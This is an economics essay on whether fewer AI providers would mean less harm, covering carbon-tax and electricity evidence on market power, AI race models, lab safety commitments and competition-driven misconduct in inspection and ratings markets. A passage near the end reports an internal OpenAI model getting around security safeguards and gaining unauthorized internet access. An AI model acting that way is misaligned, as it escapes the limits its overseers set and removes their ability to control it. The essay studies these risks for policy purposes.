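The US cement industry is highly concentrated and emits a lot of carbon. Meredith Fowlie, Mar Reguant and Stephen Ryan modelled how cement companies decide whether to enter a regional market, expand or close. If a ton of carbon does $45 of damage, the best carbon tax is only $15 a ton in inland markets and $5 on the coast, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, which summarizes the study. The coastal tax is lower because untaxed imports replace some of the domestic cement. Inland markets face little foreign competition, so the large cut from $45 to $15 is a fair measure of how much market power alone lowers the best tax, and it supports Buchanan's argument.

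A tax can also make an industry more concentrated. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2013), an earlier version of the study, found that a carbon price of $21 a ton did negligible harm to welfare if cement companies could not change their capacity. If they could shrink or close plants, the welfare loss exceeded $1 billion because the surviving companies had more market power.

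### Did power companies with market power pollute less?

The best direct evidence on Buchanan's mechanism comes from the wholesale electricity market covering Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and some neighbouring areas. Until April 1999, generating companies there had to offer power at cost. Regulators then let most of them set their own offer prices. Two companies, PECO and PPL, generated more power than their own retail customers used, so they had the most to gain from a high wholesale price. Mansur (2007), in *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?*, studied what happened to emissions.

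But a new permit scheme for nitrogen oxides began only a month later, in May 1999. Mansur therefore compared the two companies' plants with other companies' plants in the same market and with plants in New York, which faced the same permit scheme but whose market had not yet opened to competition. PECO and PPL cut their nitrogen oxide emissions by about 20 percent more than the others did.

To find the effect on the whole market, Mansur simulated how much each plant would have run if every company had behaved competitively, given actual demand, fuel costs and permit prices. Mansur attributes the gap between the simulated and actual fall in emissions to market power and other market imperfections.

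| Pollutant | Actual fall, summer 1998 to summer 1999 | Share of the fall due to market power and other imperfections |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | 15% | 42% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 21% | 36% |
| Carbon dioxide | 9% | 33% |

The shares are uncertain because they depend on the figures used for how much each plant pollutes. With another set of figures, the share for nitrogen oxides drops to about 10 percent and the share for sulphur dioxide rises to 54 percent. But market power reduced all three pollutants under both sets.

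Market power affected pollution mainly by changing which plants ran, not by reducing total output as Buchanan described. Households paid fixed rates and utilities had to supply them at any cost, so the total amount of electricity hardly responded to the wholesale price. When the two companies held back power, other plants had to replace it. The companies often held back coal power, and cleaner gas plants replaced it. Mansur expected the opposite in California, where the dominant companies would hold back gas power and older, dirtier gas plants would replace it.

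Society also gained little, because the region had a cap on nitrogen oxides and cleaner plants in Pennsylvania mostly freed up permits for plants elsewhere. Mansur valued the savings on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides at about $40 million for the summer, and put the net loss from market power at $137 million after counting these savings. Mansur (2013), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, estimated that the loss from imperfect competition would have been about 7 percent greater under a pollution tax than under permits. Permit prices fell when the dominant companies produced less, while a tax would have stayed the same.

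Replacement also matters when an AI provider raises its price or restricts access. Suppose the provider sells one fewer unit, which would have done damage d₁, and rivals replace a fraction f of that unit with a product that does damage d₂ per unit. Total harm falls only if f × d₂ is less than d₁. If rivals replace half, their product has to be more than twice as harmful to increase total harm. That seems unlikely for office work, but it is quite possible for fraud or hacking, because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

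### Why AI providers may not hold back sales

Buchanan's argument depends on market power, which AI providers may lack even though there are few of them. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought providers were close to undercutting each other down to marginal cost. If the two firms in the example did this, they would sell 8 units instead of 5.33. With damage of 3 per unit, welfare would fall from 12.4 to 8, the same as with a hundred firms.

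Even a monopolist may keep its price low while trying to win users. Suppose each unit sold today brings it v in later profits, because users form habits or build products on its model. It then behaves as if its cost were 2 − v, and sells (8 + v)/2 units. With v at 2 it sells 5, the ideal amount if each unit does damage of 3. With v at 8 it sells as much as a competitive industry, and with any higher v it sells below cost and does more damage than competition would. A provider that expects to dominate the market later has a particularly high v. The prospect of market power can therefore increase harmful output for years before the provider uses that power to raise prices and sell less.

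Subscriptions weaken the argument further. Suppose the demand curve in the example describes one typical customer's use of a model. A monopolist that charges 6 per use sells 4 uses and earns 16. If it instead charges 2 per use plus a fee of 32, the customer is just willing to pay the fee and makes 8 uses, and the monopolist earns 32. Its profit doubles, but it now sells the competitive quantity, so outsiders suffer as much harm as they would under competition. Because customers differ, no real provider could collect that much, but providers still have an incentive to charge a fee and allow plenty of use.

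Low marginal cost makes this worse because marginal cost sets the per-use price in such a plan. As the cost of answering a query approaches zero, the most profitable plan approaches unlimited use for a flat fee. In the example, that plan leads to 10 uses, more than competition produced when each use cost 2. Agents that work for hours use so much computing that providers charge for it or set limits, so the argument applies best to ordinary chat.

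### Harm that doesn't grow with sales

The example also assumes that every unit does the same damage. With AI, the few people who use it most harmfully may be willing to pay a lot. A monopolist's high price drives away the customers who value the product least. A student who wanted help with an essay may leave, while a fraudster who makes thousands of dollars from each session will stay.

Monopoly can become worse than competition when damage doesn't rise in proportion to output. At 3 per unit, total damage under competition is 24. If that 24 instead comes entirely from the 4 units that customers value most, the monopolist still sells those units, so it does as much damage as a competitive industry while supplying half the output. Welfare under monopoly falls from 12 to 0, while welfare under competition stays at 8. The figures are the same if the damage comes from how the provider built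 or tested its model rather than from any particular use. The Hugging Face break-in was harm of this second kind, and higher prices for OpenAI's products would not have prevented it.

Barnett's formula is simpler to apply here than to steel or cement if a lab can prevent harm by securing its tests or training its model differently. The lab then loses little output, so r is close to zero and the best charge is close to the full damage, whether the lab is a monopolist or one of thirty competitors. Market power is therefore a weak reason to charge an AI provider less for this kind of harm. The exception is a charge so high that the provider withdraws a useful product, which makes r large again.

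### Quality for the marginal customer

If the harm depends on how a provider builds its model, it depends on the quality the provider chooses, and a monopolist may choose a quality that serves even its own customers poorly. Michael Spence explained why in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A firm that charges everyone the same price can infer from that price what an improvement is worth to the marginal customer, who would leave if the price rose any further, but not what it is worth to everyone else.

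Suppose a reliability feature costs a monopolist 1 per unit. The marginal customer would pay 0.50 more for it, but the average customer values it at 2. The monopolist leaves it out, even though its average value exceeds its cost by 1 per unit. In AI, the marginal customer may be someone who uses a chatbot for party invitations, while a hospital that relies on the same model cares far more about errors. Conversely, if marginal customers value a feature more than the average customer does, the monopolist can provide too much of it.

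A provider can reduce this problem by selling the hospital a more reliable version at a higher price. A large provider has an advantage here because it often has to build a precaution into a model only once and can spread the cost over more sales. If the precaution costs 3 in total and adds 1 to the price of each unit, it is profitable for a monopolist that sells 4 units but not for a firm that sells 2.67, assuming sales don't change. But this advantage applies only to precautions that customers will pay for. A safeguard that protects strangers from fraud may be worth nothing to either the marginal customer or the average one, and the monopolist then has no more reason to add it than a small firm does.

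### When competition reduces the harm

When harm depends on how capable a provider makes its model, competition can have the opposite effect to the one Buchanan described. Gui and Dai (2026) study AI developers' energy use in *Power Couple?*. A developer chooses a capability x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the frontier. Its model is worth θx^λ to the market, where θ is the value of a frontier model and λ is how steeply value rises with capability. The energy needed to reach x is proportional to x^(1+α). Renewable power is cheaper than fossil power but limited, so the developer uses it first and burns fossil fuel for the rest.

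If energy use rises faster than value as capability increases, the developer stops short of the frontier and chooses a capability level that depends on energy costs. Suppose a model with capability x produces value θx and uses x² units of energy, each costing c. The developer's profit is θx − cx², which is greatest at x = θ/(2c). If two developers split the market and each faces half of θ, each chooses half the capability and uses a quarter of the energy, so together they use half as much energy as a monopolist.

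In Gui and Dai's full model of competition, two developers choose how capable to make their AI models and then set prices. As in the simple case, sharing the market reduces what a more capable AI model is worth to each developer. Competition can also make each developer's revenue rise less steeply with capability. Both effects lower the return to scaling, and the developers become more sensitive to the cost of energy.

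The result depends on market size. In a small market, only one developer survives. In a medium-sized market, competition can lead at least one of two developers to run entirely on renewable power, even when value rises faster than energy needs. In a very large market, both developers burn fossil fuel to reach the frontier, and society has to deal with the energy use of both.

The United States may already be in that last position. In the US version of the model, value rises with capability to the power of 3.46 and energy use to the power of 2.47, so a single developer goes straight to the frontier, with dedicated renewable power meeting only 0.6 percent of its needs. Two competing developers both do so once θ exceeds $170.5 billion. Gui and Dai set θ at $109 billion in their baseline, based on private investment in AI, but they also report that US investment reached about $286 billion in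 2025, which is above that threshold. The value exponent is estimated from only three years of data, although the US result held under other estimation methods.

A monopolist in Gui and Dai's model does more harm because it keeps all the extra revenue from a better AI system. In Buchanan's model, it does less because selling one more unit reduces its revenue from all the others. Market power can therefore reduce the harm from the amount of use while increasing the harm from building more capable systems. However, Gui and Dai's model covers a single period, so neither developer gains anything by reaching the frontier first.

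## How rivalry changes the speed and care of development

Reaching the frontier first can be worth far more than a year's sales if customers and investors then stay with the leader, so a lab that believes they will has a reason to hurry. Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than the firms would jointly choose, because each fears losing its place to a rival. Probably the most common argument that concentration makes AI safer is that fewer rivals should mean less racing. Formal models mostly support this argument, but they differ on how much safer a market becomes when it goes from five labs to two, and in some of them two labs are enough for an all-out race.

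### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of a race to transformative AI that Bova and colleagues later applied to windfall pledges. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

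Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth e × s, because the winner's system works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to a rival's by e. But the trim also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. Teams keep trimming until the gain, ε × e × s/μ, equals the cost, ε/n. That happens at

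s = μ/(e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams face a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams face an 80 percent risk. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its own missing precautions are less likely to matter.

Enmity (e), or how much each team dreads the others' success, matters as much as the number of teams. Five teams with an e of 0.4 take exactly the same precautions as two teams with an e of 1. Merging five teams into two therefore doesn't increase precautions if e rises from 0.4 to 1.

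A team with no rivals takes full precautions in this model, but only because their sole downside is slower development. A real monopolist also has to pay for the staff and computing that precautions require, so it may still skimp on them.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when e is 1:

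| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A higher μ means that capability counts for more and skimping for less, so the risk falls. Knowledge raises the risk because it lets a team see when skimping will help it win. If everyone's capability is public, as in the windfall example, a close second forces the leader to drop nearly all its precautions. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether the race is close, so it takes a moderate level of care.

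More teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. If e is 0.5 and μ is 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent. If μ is 1, the same change raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

Real labs know a fair amount about each other, and Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied. With public information and no lead, this model predicts that teams take no precautions, but both companies take some. One likely reason for the mismatch is that teams in the model choose only once. They can't respond when a rival speeds up, so they can't deter each other.

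### Speed and safety from one budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that divide scarce resources between developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and making it safer. AGI means a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives earlier and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

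They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, every firm loses 50 in a catastrophe, and hurried development ends in catastrophe 70 percent of the time. Even a firm certain to win would then expect 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. But a firm that drops out still loses 35 on average, because its rival may cause a catastrophe. If it stays in and wins half the time, it loses only 20 on average. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

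The critical size also determines whether limits on computing help. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms they can also lower the risk, because these firms would themselves lose from a catastrophe and so spend some of the extra resources on safety. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This is a stronger case for concentration than the share rule provides because it doesn't require anyone to own more of what gets damaged, though it does depend on firms putting some of their extra resources into safety.

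### Two reasons to hurry

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the race for first place from each lab's tendency to count only its own losses. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing between serving customers, capability research and safety research, which is fixed at 5 percent. A loss of control at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

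The danger rises with capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds. Slowing down gives that knowledge time to grow, but it also means more months at each dangerous level. In the main version, the gain in knowledge matters more, so an extra month of delay reduces the total danger by an amount Gan calls the value of a month. A lab accepts more delay only while that value is above a certain hurdle.

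If the labs acted together, the hurdle would be just the cost of receiving their profits a month later, which Gan sets at r = 0.25 percent. Three separate labs have a much higher hurdle, for two reasons:

- Each lab counts only a third of the danger its research adds, since the other two thirds fall on its rivals. A month of delay therefore has to remove three times as much danger to be worthwhile, which raises the hurdle to 0.75 percent. Gan calls this the hazard externality, and it is the share rule applied to speed.
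- A month's head start raises a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 8 percent, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. This contest for the commercial prize adds another 7.5 percentage points.

For N labs the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

κ measures how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π, which Gan sets at one half, is the prize's share of the labs' total value. With three labs, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent, 33 times what it would be if they acted together. A common rule that sets one research limit for every lab removes the contest because no lab gains or loses a head start.

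| Case | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

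### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing on research. The results therefore describe a scenario and are not evidence that labs will race this fast. The model calculates how strong the contest would have to be if they did, and how much difference a common rule would then make.

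The benefit also depends on a very long delay. Under the best common rule, labs nearly stop capability research and take almost six years. If they can delay by at most a year, the risk is still 47 percent. If every lab must spend 25 percent of its computing on safety, the risk is 4.1 percent under a common rule but 53.6 percent in a race, partly because racing labs respond by raising research to 75 percent of their computing.

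The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which change is calculated first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. If each lab instead starts by counting all the danger its own research adds but still competes for the prize, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

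The contest accounts for less of the gap when the starting risk is lower. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap drops to 44 percent. If the starting risk is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes labs choose to spend half their computing on research, because impatience and the hazard externality alone push them past that point. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites put the median risk at 5 to 10 percent, which, if accepted, would explain why labs hurry even without a contest, though the surveys didn't ask about a full-speed takeoff.

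Gan's common rule is also not the best rule for society. It maximizes the labs' joint value, so it leaves out all the harm a catastrophe would do to other people and the benefits customers would get from better models. A merged lab would leave out the same things. Counting the harm would favour going even slower, while counting the benefits would favour going faster.

### Fewer labs or open findings

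With a single lab, Gan's hurdle falls to r, just as under a common rule. Merging three labs into two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, and merging the last two lowers it by another 47. Going from five labs to four changes nothing, because both races are already as fast as the model allows. In this scenario, the market therefore has to become extremely concentrated before most of the reduction in risk occurs, and a regulator that blocked only the final merger would lose two thirds of the possible reduction.

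Gan proves that each extra lab raises the hurdle if the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are. Two labs would then each add half the danger, and three a third. The proof also assumes that each lab keeps its own computing power as others join. If every new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest peaks at three labs and then declines, so labs may do less research as their number grows. Total risk still rose with each added lab in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

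Gan finds that if every AI lab published its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace they would choose together, without any agreement or merger. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the contest would end. Each lab's research would also change everyone's arrival date and everyone's danger in the same proportion, so the lab would weigh the two exactly as it would under a common rule.

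Few real releases come close to this. A lab that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, and research it never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who can read published findings. The only danger it includes is loss of control, but criminals can also use published findings, and slower progress doesn't help the people they defraud with existing capabilities.

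### When two firms race and when they hold back

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms respond to each other by adjusting their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is below 1. While the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

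A firm can race at full speed, 1, or develop at speed g, which lets safety keep up, so racing adds capability at an extra rate of 1 − g. If both firms race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both developed at speed g. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α. The firms' choices depend on how these two amounts compare with λ, the rate of disaster during a race. If the danger grows during the race, λ is the constant rate that would make racing equally unattractive.

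| Rate of disaster λ | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both race or both pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is stable and all-out racing is not |

When the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing than they would if both held back, so they have no reason to agree to hold back. In the middle range, both would prefer that they both hold back, but neither gains by doing so alone, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. This middle range is a good reason to doubt the popular comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, which the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but here a firm that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too.

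The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the damage that one firm's progress does to the other's profits. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. In the example, raising g to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2. A patient firm is also more inclined towards pacing, because it gives more weight to the dangers that come later in a race. But a firm that is already far beyond what safety research can handle may keep racing even when the danger is high, because it would have to wait too long for safety research to catch up.

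Two firms are therefore enough for a race that never ends. The firms also consider only the danger to their own profits, so they may race at a level of risk that is far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted some of society's losses.

### Hidden progress

Pacing in the middle range relies on each firm's threat to speed up if the other does. A firm that keeps its best models internal can delay that response. If a rival sees each model only after a lag L, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival reacts, and it keeps that lead afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing survives only if the lag is below a certain limit.

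The longest lag the formula allows shrinks as the disaster rate falls. With the example's discount rate of 3 and constant disaster rate of 0.9, it allows a lag of about 0.6 of a period. At a disaster rate of 0.6, still in the middle range, it allows less than 0.1. Above the upper cutoff, pacing holds at any lag because a firm would rather hold back even if its rival doesn't. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however open the firms are.

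Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs let outside evaluators track their internal progress, but Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous. The effect depends on whether rivals can respond. In a single all-or-nothing choice, a team can use the information to decide when to gamble, while in a long contest each firm can use it to punish the other for speeding up. AI development over several years looks more like the long contest, at least until one lab is so close to a decisive breakthrough that it no longer fears a response.

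### A monopolist with rivals at the door

Models in which a single lab is careful generally assume that nobody can challenge it. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a secure monopolist has little reason to hurry, since a better product would mostly replace sales it already makes. But a threatened monopolist can have more reason to hurry than its challenger. Suppose it earns 10 a year, but if an entrant reaches the next breakthrough first, each of them will earn 3. The entrant would pay up to 3 a year for the breakthrough, while the monopolist would pay up to 7 to reach it first. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982.

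An AI monopolist would probably feel threatened by new entrants, given how quickly xAI caught up with the leaders. Entry has since become far more expensive, which gives the monopolist some protection, but large technology companies with their own chips and data centres could still afford it.

Foreign labs limit what any domestic merger can achieve. If all the American labs merged but one equally strong foreign lab remained, the risk in Gan's scenario would be 53 percent, the figure for two racing labs, rather than 6 percent, the figure for one. Fudenberg and Koh think their two-firm results may apply to the United States and China, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between those two countries. Governments may also fear a rival's success more than companies do, and in Armstrong and colleagues' formula this greater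 fear can cancel the benefit of having fewer teams.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He does want the industry to slow down. A merged American lab would start with a lead, because the best Chinese models are some months behind. By the logic of the public-information race, a longer lead allows more precautions. The lab could use the extra time for testing, but it could equally use its combined computing power to go faster.

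### What the leading labs have done

Anthropic's safety policy once included a promise of the kind these models examine. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company conceded that this had not yet happened. It kept some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little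 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Rivalry was only part of the explanation. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and inconclusive tests of whether a model had become dangerous. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. A monopolist would have the same difficulty. Anthropic added that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and cited a RAND report that called one security standard "currently not possible". A monopolist would probably also need help from national security agencies to meet that standard.

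Gan's results support Anthropic's reasoning only in part. If one of three labs cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves, but Anthropic feared that a lab slowing down alone would make the world less safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment. But Gan assumes that all labs are equally careful, while Anthropic worried that the careful one would lose the lead and its ability to do safety research. In Gan's model, rivals can also speed up in response if the prize is small compared with what the labs are worth without it.

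The decision may have damaged trust between labs, which matters most in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything.

Yet both leading labs slowed down later in the year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off the main training of its next model until at least January, though Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco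 (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei had told critics in October that the company had already held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*).

These delays don't fit well with a model in which close rivals drop all their precautions. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's account better, since OpenAI slowed after learning that the danger was greater than it had thought, and Anthropic slowed after OpenAI did. But the delays so far are short compared with those that make a difference in Gan's scenario. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to help build the next one. With Gan's figures, if one of three equal labs delayed once by two weeks, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to about 32.6 percent.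 A shared rule in the same scenario adds 51 months, and neither the two labs' own promises nor the White House Accord that six companies signed in September requires a comparable delay.

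## How competition for customers rewards or punishes care

AI providers compete to attract customers as well as to build the most capable models. Taking care can raise a provider's profits by attracting customers or lower them by driving customers away. Customers' choices depend on whether they can see the harm a careless provider causes and whether they mind it.

Suppose a provider earns 10 from each of its 100 customers and could prevent some harm with a precaution that costs 200 in total. If the precaution displeases customers, 5 leave when the provider is a monopolist, because their only alternative is to do without, and 30 leave when the provider has close rivals. The precaution then changes the provider's profit as follows.

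| Kind of harm | Monopolist | Provider with close rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that customers see and dislike, such as wrong answers | −150 | +100 |
| Harm that customers can't see, or harm to others that they don't mind | −200 | −200 |
| Harm to others that customers want, such as help with a scam | −250 | −500 |

Competition makes the precaution profitable when customers see the harm and dislike it. If they can't see the harm, they don't leave, and nobody pays for the precaution, however many rivals there are. If customers want the harmful service, the precaution drives them away and competition doubles its cost, so an expected legal penalty of 400 for skipping it would lead the monopolist to take the precaution but not the provider with rivals.

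Competition also tends to reduce the profit on each customer, which weakens the incentive to prevent even visible harm. If each customer brings in a profit of 5 instead of 10, losing 30 customers costs only 150, so the provider with rivals skips the precaution too.

### When the customer wants the harm

Misconduct can spread through a competitive market even if most owners dislike it. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumes that richer owners will give up more profit to behave ethically. Suppose shoes sell for 20 a pair and cost 15 to make with adult workers or 13 with children. An owner who refuses to employ children still earns 5 a pair. Once rivals hire children and cut the price to 16, an owner who still refuses earns 1 a pair instead of 3, and at a price of 14 that owner loses money. Shoppers do little to prevent this, because most want cheap shoes and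 don't care who makes them.

Shleifer argues that moral pressure works better where competition is weaker. Protesters can get Nike to change its conduct because it earns extra profit from its brand, but an anonymous subcontractor has no profit to spare. Market power therefore helps only if the owner would spend the profit on ethical conduct. Shleifer also expects competition to improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer societies pay for and enforce higher standards, although firms that behave well may not survive long enough to benefit.

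Vehicle emissions tests are a good way to check this argument, because drivers want to pass and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. In New York, private garages run the tests at a price fixed by law, so they can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Most garages also sold repairs, so being strict could lose them repair work as well as future tests.

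| Group | Change in pass rate with one more rival nearby, percentage points |
|---|---|
| All tests, without controls | +0.07 |
| All tests, with controls for the car, year and area | +0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000, which are easier to pass fraudulently | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Established facilities | +0.07 |
| Facilities open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars, whose owners shop around less | about 0 |

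Facilities that tested only their own organisation's fleet, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other testing facilities were nearby. That makes it unlikely that garages in dense areas passed more cars only because the cars were better kept or because the garages learned tricks from each other. But the average effect of competition is small. Since 93 percent of cars pass, a garage with one more rival passes about one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed.

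The effect was much larger in Chile, where the government decides how many inspection firms serve each local market. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) covers more than 50 markets, about half of which had a single firm. The government added firms in 13 of them between 2013 and 2024, and the paper compares the same cars and firms before and after a rival arrived. Among cars at least ten years old, the share passing the whole inspection at the established firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate on the emissions part rose from 90 to about 95 percent, so the failure rate fell by about half. Monitoring stations in markets with a new rival recorded about 20 percent more air pollution.

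Most of this change came when a monopoly ended, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where drivers already had many garages to choose from. Two firms would be better off if both stayed honest, because they share the same drivers either way and cheating puts their government concessions at risk. In practice they failed to coordinate even on staying honest, so Barahona and colleagues recommend a single firm for each market. Competition did not measurably improve cleanliness or access. Inspections became 26 percent faster, but the inspectors may have been checking less.

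If AI works the same way, a merger that leaves three providers would do little to stop them from giving customers harmful services, since most of the difference is between having one firm and having two. The same was true in Gan's model of racing labs. However, an unregulated AI monopolist, unlike a Chilean one, would have no concession to lose for cheating. AI providers can also compete for customers on price and ability, not only on leniency.

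### Paying for a good grade

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds, and investors rely on the ratings. An agency that inflates ratings to please its clients risks its reputation, which is worth more when competition is weak. Suppose an agency earns a profit of 10 a year, which makes its future business worth 100 at a discount rate of 10 percent. Inflating a rating brings in 15 but has a 30 percent chance of destroying that business. The expected loss is 30, so the agency stays honest. If a new rival cuts the agency's profit to 4 a year, the expected loss falls to 12 and inflating the rating becomes profitable.

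*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it rose faster in some industries than in others. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share (one standard deviation) was associated with higher ratings from the established agencies, equivalent to raising one company in five by one notch, or about one in nine with tighter controls.

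The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies with "speculative" ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with "investment-grade" ratings where Fitch had a small market share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large one. Companies' accounts predicted default equally well in both cases, so Fitch had apparently not expanded mainly into industries where default was hard to foresee. Companies also could not hide bad ratings, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost all US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays.

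Other economists dispute the rise in ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. That makes the ratings evidence weaker than the evidence from Chile, where new rivals arrived on known dates. In the market for rating government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found signs that another agency, DBRS, used relatively lenient ratings to gain market share, though growing pressure from regulators weakened the temptation to do so.

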